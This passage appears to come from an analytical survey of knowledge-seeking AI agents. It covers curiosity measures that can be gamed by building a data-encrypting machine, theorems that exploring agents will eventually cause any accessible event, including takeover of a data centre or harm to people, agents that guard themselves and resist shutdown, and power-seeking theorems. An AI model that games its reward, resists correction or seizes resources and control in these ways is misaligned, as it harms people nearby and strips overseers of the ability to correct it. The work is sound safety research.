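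The information seeker does best. Before it sees the key, it gives equal weight to all 2²⁵⁶ possible keys. Afterwards it gives all the weight to one, so the KL divergence is 256 bits. Encrypting two gigabytes instead of one wouldn't increase this. It could get the same 256 bits by tossing a coin 256 times and treating the results as facts to discover, so it has no reason to build the machine.

Even those 256 bits depend on the agent's hypotheses. Aslanides notes that knowledge is an objective quantity only once somebody has chosen the hypotheses and the prior. As with the positions of air molecules, the keys are worth nothing to an agent that treats them as random, but an agent with a separate hypothesis for every possible series of keys has a reason to keep asking for more keys. Orseau's claim that knowledge can't be faked is therefore most convincing for an ideal information seeker whose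 hypotheses don't make arbitrary random details worth learning.

Whether the trick works also depends on how designers measure information gain. Herrmann and Schmidhuber mention that one can measure it over an agent's predictions of existing data instead of over a fixed list of hypotheses. If a limited agent predicts each bit of the stored gigabyte separately, the key moves 8 billion predictions from 50% to certainty. Those changes add up to 8 billion bits, so a measure of this kind would be open to the trick.

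### Whether more computation would help

Looks examined how much the objection depends on the agent's limits. If there is no penalty for running time and the agent can use almost any program, the objection no longer applies. The agent can store a short stretch of the data and a program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces it, so reading the seed saves almost nothing.

He also considered a penalty of one bit for each doubling of a program's running time. Looks calculates that reading the seed then saves only about log n bits, or 8 bits for a 256-bit seed. A stricter count would include the data the program has to store, but this adds only about 256 more bits. Either way, the reward is tiny compared with 8 billion bits.

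But Schmidhuber meant his principle for agents that can't run such a search, as Looks points out. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Even the Sun-powered machine from the Riemann example, testing one key per instruction, would need about 10²⁷ years to try them all. So a limited agent is still exposed to the trick even if it gathers all the computing power in the solar system.

Looks suggests giving different weights to different kinds of data, so that the agent is rewarded for compressing books or pictures of faces but not for compressing a pseudorandom sequence. He admits that this is less elegant. The designer then also has to decide which knowledge is worth having, and the agent may find worthless data that the designer didn't think to exclude.

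A more principled approach is to measure only the structure that an agent with limited computing power can learn. Finzi and colleagues define a quantity called epiplexity, which is roughly the size of the model that gives the shortest description of the data within a fixed computing budget. It leaves out whatever looks random to an agent with that budget. By this definition, the encrypted gigabyte contains almost no structure before the agent sees the key and only a few thousand bits afterwards, the length of the short program. An agent that maximized epiplexity would have little interest in the machine.

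Real systems would have to estimate it, though, and the trick can inflate an estimate. Finzi and colleagues give one rough method, which plots a model's prediction error as it trains and takes the area between the curve and its final level. If the model fails to predict 8 billion encrypted bits, then reads the key and predicts everything that follows, the area is about 8 billion bits. The method works for comparing datasets that somebody else has chosen, but an agent that chooses its own data could exploit it.

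The newer form of compression progress seems just as exposed. Herrmann and Schmidhuber are most interested in observations that let an agent shorten its description of what it has already stored. A revealed key is one example, since it looks random on its own but shortens the description of a gigabyte of data.

The encryption machine also gives such an agent a strong reason to defend itself. Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker isn't a survival agent because it has no endless supply of maximum utility. An agent that seeks compression progress and has limited computation can create that supply by building the machine. The machine gives it close to the maximum for as long as both keep running, so the agent would care about almost nothing except protecting itself and the machine, like a reward seeker with a delusion box. It would also want more sensors, because doubling the number of bits it takes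 in per second doubles its reward. At 8 million bits per second, it finishes a gigabyte about every 17 minutes.

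## Exploration thorough enough to destroy the explorer

A knowledge seeker has a reason to protect itself, because it can't learn anything once it is gone. But to keep itself safe it must know what is dangerous, and an agent that is still exploring has to find that out, which can be fatal. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that, under one assumption about the world, a reward seeker that explores enough to guarantee good long-run performance ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

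Most research on learning agents avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can get from any situation to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) similarly points out that trial and error works only if catastrophe is impossible.

### Doing well eventually

Like Orseau's first agents, a reward seeker can be asymptotically optimal, meaning that it eventually does as well as anyone could from its position. Let V be the reward it can expect from now on, discounted and scaled so that 1 means the maximum reward forever, and let V* be what the best policy would get from the same position. The agent is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if, in every computable world,

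V* − V → 0 with probability 1

An agent is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over its life shrinks to zero. For example, suppose one lever pays out two times in three and another one time in three. A weakly optimal agent could keep pulling the worse lever at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on forever, because these pulls make up only 0.1% of its first million steps. A strongly optimal agent's probability of pulling the worse lever has to fall toward zero.

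Since even an agent stuck in a trap meets this standard, it is surprising that meeting it should be so dangerous.

### Every event happens or becomes inaccessible

Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues relies on what they call the No Heaven assumption, that V never approaches 1 in the true world. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but it can't settle into receiving it almost all the time. Under this assumption, for any strongly asymptotically optimal agent and any event E, with probability 1, E either happens or becomes inaccessible.

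An event is accessible if three things exist:

- a situation that the agent could recognise and that recurs infinitely often
- a plan with a fixed number of steps
- a fixed probability ε, greater than zero, such that carrying out the plan in that situation causes the event with at least that probability

If an event becomes inaccessible, there comes a time after which the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity of this kind.

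Now let E be the agent's destruction. Either something destroys the agent, or it becomes unable to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call being "incapacitated". A chess program is no worse for being unable to destroy itself, but a capable agent in the real world would have to lose many abilities before it had no way to do so. They compare this to mental hospitals, where staff know that even a pen gives a patient a means of self-destruction.

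A powerful agent that stored copies of itself all over the world to escape both outcomes could still destroy itself, as long as it could find and delete the copies. An agent that tries everything will eventually try that. To satisfy the theorem without being destroyed, it would have to make itself impossible for anyone to destroy, including itself.

Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave destruction undefined. It could mean that the agent's reward is zero from then on, or that its actions no longer affect what it observes. The theorem covers both because it applies to any event.

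### Why such an agent tries everything

Suppose a factory has a red button, and the agent has pressed it three times without any benefit. The proof shows that the agent must press it again:

1. Imagine a world exactly like the true one, except that the fourth press brings the maximum reward forever.
2. Nothing the agent has seen distinguishes this world from the true one, and nothing will unless it presses the button again.
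3. In the imagined world, pressing the button is worth 1. An agent that never presses it again earns what it would earn in the true world, which stays below 1 by the No Heaven assumption. The gap between the agent and the best policy therefore never closes.
4. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent has to close the gap in every computable world, including this one, so it can't leave the button alone forever.

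The same reasoning applies to the fifth press and every later one, so the agent presses the button infinitely often. It also applies to any computable plan, however long, that the agent could try in a recurring situation.

If each attempt has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This falls toward zero as the attempts continue.

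Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker theorem for weakly optimal agents. It covers only dangers that keep arising in a fixed share of the agent's time, so the agent might escape a danger that arises more and more rarely.

The proof holds however improbable the imagined world is. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out on a great deal by never finding out, but he thought flying was unlikely and never tested it, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump.

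### How Inq's curiosity fades

Inq, the reward seeker that sometimes explores as KL-KSA would, is strongly asymptotically optimal as long as it doesn't become more and more farsighted with age. At each step it considers expeditions of every length m, including ones that it could have begun a few steps earlier. It takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

ρ = min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η × G }

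where G is the information gain expected from the whole expedition when it began, and η is a constant that the designers choose. The rest of the time, Inq takes whatever action it expects to bring the most reward.

The first term is a cap that stops the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. At any step there are up to m expeditions of length m to consider, one for each possible starting time, so together the caps come to

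Σ m/(m²(m + 1)) = 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1

If η is 1, Inq has a 10% chance of performing a one-step experiment that it expects to yield 0.1 bits. If it expects the experiment to yield 3 bits, the chance is 50%, the maximum for a single step.

Cohen and colleagues prove by contradiction that ρ must fall to zero. Suppose the probability of some m-step expedition were at least δ > 0 infinitely often. Each time, the expedition would have an expected gain of at least δ/η bits if completed, and Inq would complete it with a probability of at least δᵐ. Inq would therefore expect to gain at least δᵐ⁺¹/η bits each time, which would add up to infinite information. This is impossible because Inq's prior has finite entropy.

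Inq's probability of exploring falls to zero, but it can still try everything infinitely often if the probability falls slowly enough. Suppose that η is 1 and that, from step 2 onward, a one-step experiment is expected to yield 1/t bits at step t. Inq then performs it with probability 1/t and gains 1/t² bits on average. These gains add up to only about 0.64 bits over its whole life, but the expected number of experiments grows without limit, from about 13 in the first million steps to about 20 in the first billion.

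These figures also show that the theorem's conclusion may take a very long time to come true. If each experiment had a 1% chance of destroying Inq, the chance of destruction within a billion steps would be about 18%. It would reach 50% only after about 10³⁰ steps, which at a million steps per second would take far longer than the universe has existed. The theorem sets no time limit, so it doesn't establish that curiosity would destroy a real agent during its working life. But an agent of this kind explores most when it is new and knows least about what is dangerous.

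### Traps that a knowledge seeker expects

Orseau et al. proved that KL-KSA avoids the traps it expects. This is consistent with the theorem because Inq's guarantee has to hold in every computable world, so Inq can't ignore the world in which the next jump brings endless reward, however improbable that world is. KL-KSA maximizes an average over its hypotheses, so it can give that world almost no weight and avoid the jump. It can also miss a real trap if it gives almost no weight to the hypothesis that the trap exists.

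The proof also doesn't carry over directly to KL-KSA. A world can give the maximum reward forever after the next press of a button, but it can't give endless information in the same way, because each thing the agent learns leaves it with less to learn. Leike and Hutter report that KL-KSA is itself strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable worlds, but they measure its performance there by the information it gains rather than by reward.

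### What the theorem means for people nearby

Since the theorem covers any event, E could also be a fire in the laboratory, a power cut at a hospital or the agent's takeover of a data centre. If the agent keeps getting opportunities to cause the event, it eventually will. It tries because it can't rule out that this attempt will benefit it, even if it doesn't want the event or expect to benefit.

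This is a different route to harm from instrumental convergence. An agent that tries everything will eventually seize computers if it can, but it will also eventually switch them off. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that the agent would hold on to power, though it could still harm the people who depend on those computers.

A harm can also become inaccessible, either because people remove the opportunities for it or because the agent destroys itself first. People can't rely on the agent destroying itself in time. Suppose each round of exploration has a 2% chance of destroying the agent and a 1% chance of seriously injuring somebody, but never does both. The injury would then come first a third of the time. Removing the opportunities is also hard, because a lock that fails once in a thousand attempts won't hold against unlimited attempts.

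KL-KSA's aversion to traps protects other people even less, because the agent avoids only events that would stop it from learning. An explosion that kills the laboratory staff but leaves the instruments intact isn't a trap for the agent, and may even be informative. The agent has a reason to avoid the explosion only if it expects somebody to respond by shutting it down or restricting its research.

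One proposal, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), does cover harm to others. It describes an idealized agent that plans pessimistically. Its designers can make it as likely as they like that the agent avoids causing any unprecedented event of up to a chosen complexity. This includes harmful events, and nobody has to define harm for the agent. The agent also earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. But it is practical only with very simple hypotheses, and its caution conflicts with knowledge seeking, since a truly new experiment is itself an unprecedented event.

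### Whether an agent could explore less

The simplest way to escape the theorem is to give up the guarantee, which AIXI lacks because it can stop exploring too early. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, an agent explores at first and then gives up. It can always earn 0.5 per step from one lever. A second lever pays nothing before some unknown step and 1 per pull afterwards. The agent thinks there is a 25% chance that the second lever already works and a 50% chance that it never will. If it discounts each step by a factor of 0.9, trying the second lever once at the start is worth

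0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

which beats the 0.5 it would get by never trying. But if the lever fails at step 100, the chance that it will ever work has dropped to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent gives up for good.

Michael Cohen and colleagues think that giving up on asymptotic optimality seems reasonable given their theorem. When Cohen presented *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* online, a reader asked why the paper didn't simply recommend agents like AIXI, which are "Bayes-optimal", meaning they do as well as possible on average under their prior. Cohen replied that Bayes-optimality guarantees very little about how much an agent explores, because almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior. A Bayes-optimal agent balances learning against safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but it may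 still get the balance wrong.

Another reader objected that people know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so a sensible agent doesn't need to explore as though they might. Cohen agreed that a good policy for the true world exists and that an agent could follow it, but argued that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty, an agent must still choose between giving up some knowledge and risking its own destruction.

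Rohin Shah, editor of the AI safety digest Alignment Newsletter, accepted that an agent needs a mentor if it must never make a dangerous mistake. But he thought an agent with a good model of the world could explore safely in a narrower sense, by looking for situations where it doesn't know what will happen but is confident that nothing permanently bad will. Shah tries new foods this way, not knowing whether he will like them but fairly sure they won't poison him.

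This is a sensible description of how careful people learn, and it would rule out most of the reckless behaviour in the theorem. It would also leave some questions unanswered, because there is always a computable world in which the next unfamiliar dish brings endless reward and the agent declines to eat it. The remaining danger is that the agent's model is wrong about which experiments are reversible, which the agent can't safely test. Cohen's advice was "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He would have a person or some other trusted party explore on the agent's behalf.

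### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues propose, follows this advice. It seeks reward and decides when to explore by a rule much like Inq's, but it explores by letting a mentor choose its actions for a while. It keeps hypotheses about the world and about how the mentor behaves, and the more it expects to learn about either, the more likely it is to hand over control. Its curiosity therefore affects when it asks for help, but the mentor chooses which risks to take while exploring.

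Cohen and colleagues prove two things about Mentee, assuming that its hypotheses include the truth about the world and the mentor and that it doesn't become ever more farsighted:

- The probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero.
- In the long run, it expects at least as much reward as the mentor would get from the same position.

The first result holds because Mentee, like Inq, has only a finite amount to learn. The second holds because an agent with nothing left to learn from its mentor can predict how well the mentor's approach would work, and will switch to it if it looks better than its own. Mentee can also surpass the mentor, which a pure imitator generally can't.

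The mentor has to be safe but doesn't have to be good at the task. Cohen and colleagues argue that people can be safe mentors even where they couldn't recognise a danger, because some dangerous sequences of actions are too complicated or unfamiliar for anyone to think of. A mentor who can recognise dangerous actions could veto them instead, which would interfere less with the agent's work.

They tested Mentee in AIXIjs, on a 10-by-10 grid. About a fifth of the tiles had a dispenser that gave a reward of 1 three times out of four, and about a fifth had a trap that gave −30 at every step after an agent entered it. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward than Inq, BayesExp, the Thompson sampling agent and the mentor. It deferred to the mentor on only about 6.7% of its steps. The three other learning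 agents explored until they fell into traps.

This comparison isn't quite fair, because only Mentee could get advice from someone who knew where the traps were. The result is better evidence that a little safe advice can be enough than that Mentee explores more cleverly. The other agents' failure is still informative, because they started out believing that any unseen tile was as likely to be a trap as to be empty, and their curiosity led them into traps anyway.

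When Mentee isn't deferring to its mentor, it does what it expects to bring the most reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it could then generalize badly and destroy itself. It would still meet the guarantee in the second result, because the mentor couldn't do any better from that point. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) criticise guarantees of this kind because an agent can meet them while stuck forever.

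They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and lives a separate life, so a fatal mistake counts against the agent permanently. They prove that an agent can bring its average shortfall per step down to zero by this stricter standard while asking for help less and less often. The proof assumes that the agent can tell how similar its situation is to earlier ones and apply what it learned there. The agent asks for help when nothing in its experience is similar enough.

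The guarantee may take a very long time to be of use. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the average shortfall after T steps shrinks in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

Leaving out constant factors, the bound reaches 10% after 10,000 steps if one number is enough, and after 10²² steps if it takes ten.

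## What the power-seeking theorems say about an information goal

Every agent described so far has one known goal. Several researchers have tried to prove more generally that power helps with *most* goals. We can learn little from their theorems about an agent that wants information, partly because information is an unusual thing to want and partly because a claim about most goals can be false for any given one.

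### Why most reward functions favour more options

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents in a Markov decision process, a world with a finite number of states in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

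In the paper's main example, the agent stands at a junction with three exits. One exit leads to shutdown, a state the agent can never leave. The left exit leads to a room with two states, only one of which the agent can stay in. The right exit leads to a similar room where it can stay in either. The paper defines an agent's power as the reward it could get from its position, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1 and only the long-run average counts, the agent's power is 1/2 at shutdown, 7/12 in the left room and 2/3 in the right room.

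These figures depend on how one draws the rewards, so Turner and colleagues look for a more general claim. They take a reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. In an example from Thorstad, shutdown is worth 3, each state in the left room is worth 2 and each state in the right room is worth 1. An agent with these rewards shuts itself down. If we swap the rewards of shutdown and one state in the right room, the agent goes right instead.

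The right room contains a copy of everything the left room offers. Whenever a reward function makes going left better, swapping rewards between the matching states makes going right better. So at least as many reassignments favour going right as going left, which is the paper's sense of "most". A further theorem shows that agents maximizing their long-run average reward tend to end up in the larger of two similar sets of final states, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

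Even in this model, the option that gives an agent more power isn't always optimal. In another of the paper's examples, one route can reach three final states and a second route can reach only two of those three. The first route gives the agent more power, but it is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because it is a detour to the two states that both routes reach. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that farsighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

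### Resources from regions the agent doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) includes resources in its model. The model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent assigns resources to the regions and takes actions there, which may use up resources or produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states. It is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's possible states equally.

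The argument relies on a "cheap lunch", which is a plan for one region that eventually replaces any resources it uses and at some point yields extra. For example, solar panels eventually generate more energy than it took to build them. Extra resources never reduce what the agent can do, so they can't hurt it, and they help if its best plan requires them.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, restates the three resulting theorems:

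1. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it can add a cheap lunch there to its best plan without making the plan worse, provided that the plan leaves enough resources free.
2. If the extra resources would let it do better elsewhere, every optimal plan extracts resources from the region.
3. If the agent does care about the region, but never by more than some amount c, every optimal plan still extracts resources when the gain elsewhere exceeds c.

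A toy universe made of bits illustrates the third theorem. The agent values bits that are set to 1, and it can destroy one of them to get the energy to set another bit to 1. Suppose a bit set to 1 is worth 1 in the region where people live and 3 in another region. The agent then destroys the bits in the human region, gaining 2 each time. If the human region has the higher value instead, the agent still interferes, filling it with 1s whether or not the people there want them.

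*Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'* uses a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as its example of a goal. The model suits that goal fairly well because a machine that wants a written proof cares only about the region where it will store the proof. It is indifferent to the rest of the universe and will use the rest for resources.

### What the agent already knows

The agent has little to find out in either model. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent picks its whole sequence of actions in advance and can foresee each action's fixed result. Turner and colleagues allow for chance, but an optimal policy in their model is one an agent would choose if it already knew how the world works. An agent that wants only to learn which world it is in would therefore have nothing to learn in either model.

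Both models also attach value to the state of the world, whereas information gain depends on what the agent believed beforehand. For example, an agent might face five closed boxes, each containing a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. It must choose between shutting down, opening the one box that stands on its own, and entering a hall where it can open any two of the other four.

There are six ways to choose two boxes from four. With the single box and shutdown, this makes eight possible final states. If all eight have different rewards, the highest reward is in the hall in six out of eight reassignments, or 75%. An information seeker that knows nothing about the boxes also chooses the hall, because it expects 2 bits there. But suppose somebody has already told it what the boxes in the hall contain:

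| | Shut down | Open the single box | Enter the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reassigned rewards that favour it | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75% |
| Bits, if the agent knows no contents | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Bits, if it knows the hall's contents | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bits, if it knows all the contents | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent now prefers the single box, although the hall still offers six times as many options. If it knows the contents of every box, it doesn't mind being shut down. The layout of the world is the same in all three cases, so the counting argument gives the same answer.

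One can try to repair this by including the agent's beliefs in the state, such as "the agent knows that box 1 contains a 0". A reward function could then value each state by how much the agent knows. However, the theorem applies only if one set of prospects contains a copy of another. Opening the single box leads to one of two states of knowledge with probability 1/2 each, while opening two boxes in the hall leads to one of four with probability 1/4 each. No relabelling turns the first prospect into the second, so the theorem doesn't apply to this choice. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their condition hard to meet.

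Reassigning the rewards would also produce goals that have little to do with curiosity. One such goal might reward the agent for learning that box 3 contains a 1 and punish it for learning that the box contains a 0. Counting the bits an information seeker gains is a more direct way to study it than finding out what most of these goals favour.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model has a different problem. It adds up the values of separate regions, but the information in two regions can overlap. If a box in one region always contains the same bit as a box in another, opening both gives the agent 1 bit, not 2.

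Their reasoning still applies when the regions are unrelated. A knowledge seeker's interest in a region protects it only while the agent can learn more by studying the region than by using it. Suppose the agent could learn 5 more bits from a region by leaving it intact, or 20 bits elsewhere by turning it into instruments. If it can't do both, it turns the region into instruments. A region from which the agent has nothing left to learn gets no protection.

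### Power over lotteries

Tarsney uses a more flexible model, a decision tree in which choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. A complete plan gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. The agent's position determines which lotteries it can choose from, and more power means a wider choice of lotteries.

Tarsney then asks what an agent with a random utility function would do. He assumes that the random draw favours no outcome in advance and rules out no utility function, and that the agent almost certainly cares about something. He compares positions in four ways:

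| What the more powerful position offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| All the lotteries of the other position, and more | Chooses it more often than not |
| All of those lotteries, with room to shift each one slightly in any direction | Chooses it with probability 1 |
| The same as in the first row, but only after somebody relabels the outcomes | Chooses it at least half the time |
| The same as in the second row, but only after somebody relabels the outcomes | Chooses it more often than not |

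Money, energy and computing power can give an agent the kind of power in the second row if they make it more likely to succeed at whatever it tries. Such an agent will also accept some small risk to get this power. Tarsney admits that the assumption that resources help with *any* aim is rather idealized.

The first row implies that an information seeker never has a reason to refuse a new ability if it keeps all the options it already had. An agent that gains options without losing any can't be worse off under any utility function over the outcomes, and the outcomes can include what the agent ends up knowing. The box example is consistent with this, because an agent that enters the hall gives up the single box. If a door led from the hall back to the single box, even an agent that knew the hall's contents would lose nothing by entering.

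Abilities without drawbacks are rare, though, and Tarsney accepts that real options can hardly ever be compared this simply. He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents prefer. Suppose there are four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them and gets each of the others with probability 1/3. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one of them to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is content with every outcome but one prefers the first position, which gives it a utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes prefers the second, because it gets that outcome with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3.

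A knowledge-seeking agent may be satisfied by very few outcomes or by most of them. If it wants the answer to one hard question, very few outcomes satisfy it, so it will want the power to make those outcomes likely. If it already knows nearly everything it wants to know, most outcomes suit it, and it will care more about preventing the few that would destroy its knowledge.

Tarsney thinks his results are most useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find such power attractive unless their prospects were already very good or they had to give up a great deal to get it. In a world full of rivals, where seeking power is dangerous and closes off other options, he thinks the results may be little help in predicting what an agent will do.

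### Information as a means to power

The earlier remark that information never has negative value is based on Good's theorem, named after the statistician I. J. Good. The theorem applies to free information and to agents that maximize expected utility. Tarsney explains it in terms of lotteries. An agent that receives information can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway, so it keeps every lottery it could already choose and may gain others.

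Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors. An agent that has to guess wins half the time. If it can first consult a free clue that is right 90% of the time, it wins 90% of the time.

Good's theorem is a sound reason to expect agents with all sorts of goals to want information. But the question about knowledge seekers is whether an agent that wants information for its own sake also wants power, and the theorem doesn't answer it. Information could be useful for most goals even if power were not useful for gathering information.

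The theorem does suggest that a knowledge seeker may become powerful without trying to. Turner and colleagues describe an agent in a world with five final states. At first it knows nothing and acts at random. Later it knows how to reach three of the final states, and eventually all five. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent's power rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and then to 5/6 as it learns, even though its position stays the same. An agent motivated only by curiosity could therefore still concern people who worry about what a powerful agent could do.

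### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad makes several objections to using these theorems as evidence that AI will disempower humanity. One is that Turner and colleagues' results concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not taking over the world. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires. According to Thorstad, it supports only a few common tendencies, such as preserving options and leaving less to chance. An information seeker is partly an exception to the second tendency, because it looks for experiments whose results it can't yet predict.

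The best reply is to make the weaker claim that an agent resisting shutdown is already a serious problem, because switching it off is its designers' simplest way to correct a mistake. The theorems don't show how hard a knowledge seeker would resist, but one can calculate that from how much it still has to learn, as in the earlier example of an agent deciding whether to build a better instrument.

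In one of his objections, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the two rooms offer, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either designers can make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would notice that all these states are much the same. In the second case, counting states is a poor way to predict the agent's behaviour, so the result about shutdown is in doubt too.

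The second conclusion is right about counting states, but it doesn't remove the danger. For an information seeker that understands how Dreamland works, Dreamland is another trap, like being switched off. This follows from the agent's goal rather than the number of states.

Another objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He would rob her if the values he gives to these outcomes were swapped, but that is no reason to expect him to rob anybody. In his 2024 paper, he similarly objects that the theorems don't account for the designers, who don't choose rewards at random.

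Turner and colleagues can reply that their theorem describes what to expect when nobody knows which goal an agent will end up with. They grant that designers try to choose good rewards, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. This reply is stronger the less predictable the results of training are, but it doesn't help when the goal is known. If an agent wants only information, the rearranged goals are irrelevant, and one has to work out what that agent would do. Its behavior may be more or less worrying than the theorem suggests.

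Thorstad also argues that the theorems concern agents clever enough to overpower humanity, yet model them with the tools of simple reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Tarsney's framework largely avoids this objection because it allows any utility function over outcomes. It still assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, which real systems may not do.

The last objection is that the agents in the models lack moral understanding or don't act on it. Thorstad quotes Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligent system that is told to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible and, within weeks, has given every living person tumours to test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, whether it would do this if curing cancer quickly were its only aim. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

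This is decent evidence that a language model doesn't take such an instruction literally. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do when it acts over a long period, because the model only had to answer a question. It is no evidence about a pure knowledge seeker, which has no moral goals. Thorstad's proposed fix for Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent doesn't apply to a pure knowledge seeker either. He points out that designers could give the human region a high value, so that resources would flow into it, but a pure knowledge seeker has no such value to set.

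### Wanting resources and wanting control

Power can mean having resources, such as energy, instruments and processors, or having control, which is the ability to decide what happens. An information seeker may want one much more than the other. An astronomer needs a large telescope but doesn't need to control the stars. Someone testing a drug may need very little equipment but has to decide who gets it. Russell's cancer machine needs control over people's bodies more than it needs another data centre.

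Control matters because some hypotheses make the same predictions until somebody intervenes. Suppose half of all patients choose to take a drug, and 80% of them recover, compared with 50% of the others. Perhaps the drug works, or perhaps healthier people tend to choose it. Both hypotheses fit these figures, so an agent that watches a million more patients gains no information about which is true.

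Now suppose the agent decides by coin toss who takes the drug. If the drug works, 80% of the patients who get it should still recover. If it does nothing, only 65% should, because these patients are no healthier than average. When the two hypotheses are equally likely, the first treated patient gives the agent about 0.02 bits, and a few hundred patients would usually be enough to show whether the drug works. In this case, a little control over who gets the drug is more useful to the agent than any improvement in its instruments.

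Turner and colleagues describe empowerment, one measure of control, as the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and what it observes a chosen number of steps later. Mutual information is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about, so an agent that can choose among four has an empowerment of 2 bits. Turner and colleagues criticise the measure because it depends on the number of steps chosen, and because it can give two positions equal scores even when one allows much more control over what happens along the way.

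An agent can be fully empowered, in the sense of having complete control over what it sees, when it has nothing left to learn from seeing it. For example, an agent might face a panel with four switches, each of which lights a different one of four lamps. It doesn't know the wiring, and all 24 possibilities are equally likely. The first switch it presses gives it 2 bits, the second about 1.58 bits and the third 1 bit. By then it can work out what the fourth switch does, so pressing that one teaches it nothing. It could have lit any of the lamps from the start, but now it knows which switch to press for each one.

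This trade-off is general. For any single observation,

expected information gain + foreseeable control ≤ size of the observation in bits

Foreseeable control is the mutual information between the agent's action and the observation, calculated from the agent's predictions. The bound follows from the definitions, because the part of an observation that the agent can predict from its action can't also tell it something new. For example, seeing which of four lamps lights up provides 2 bits. Both bits can be information at the start, but by the end both are control. Bigger sensors allow more of each, which gives an information seeker another reason to want resources.

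Influence also runs in the other direction, from what an agent observes to what it does next. This is called plasticity, and it is the counterpart of empowerment. If an agent dictates all of its observations, they contain only what it put there, so they give it no new reason to change its behaviour. An agent with no influence at all can still respond to what it observes, but it can't press the switches to find out how they work.

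An information seeker therefore wants to control the conditions of an experiment but not its result. If it is curious about how people behave, it has a reason not to dictate what they do, since it would learn nothing from watching them obey it. But this protection is limited. The agent may still want to control their circumstances, as experimenters do with laboratory animals. Once it can predict their behaviour, it learns nothing more by leaving them free. And if they might switch it off mid-experiment, it has a reason to control them even if doing so teaches it nothing.

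## Game-playing agents trained on curiosity alone

Most of the evidence so far comes from proofs and worked examples about ideal agents. Researchers have also trained neural networks whose only or main reward is for finding things they can't yet predict. These experiments usually take place in video games, where researchers can ignore the score and observe how curiosity makes the agents behave. They are a rough test of the predictions that a knowledge-seeking agent will try to stay alive and will collect things that help it learn more.

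### A reward for failed predictions

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, ran the first large study of agents with no other reward. They used 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two 3D mazes, a juggling task and an ant-like robot with eight joints. The curiosity reward works as follows:

1. One neural network turns the screen into a list of numbers, its "features".
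2. A second network predicts the features of the next screen from the current screen and the agent's action.
3. The agent acts, and its reward is the squared distance between the predicted features and the real ones.
4. The second network trains on the result, so a similar situation usually earns less next time.

The agent is therefore a practical agent similar to Orseau's first agents, which sought surprise. It gets little reward from what it can already predict, so it has to find new things that it can't.

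The features affect what the agent is curious about. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the errors. Features from a network with fixed random weights did surprisingly well. A third method trains the features to reveal which action the agent took between two screens, so they mostly capture things the agent can affect. With these features, the agents collected more game points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, compared with 70% for random features.

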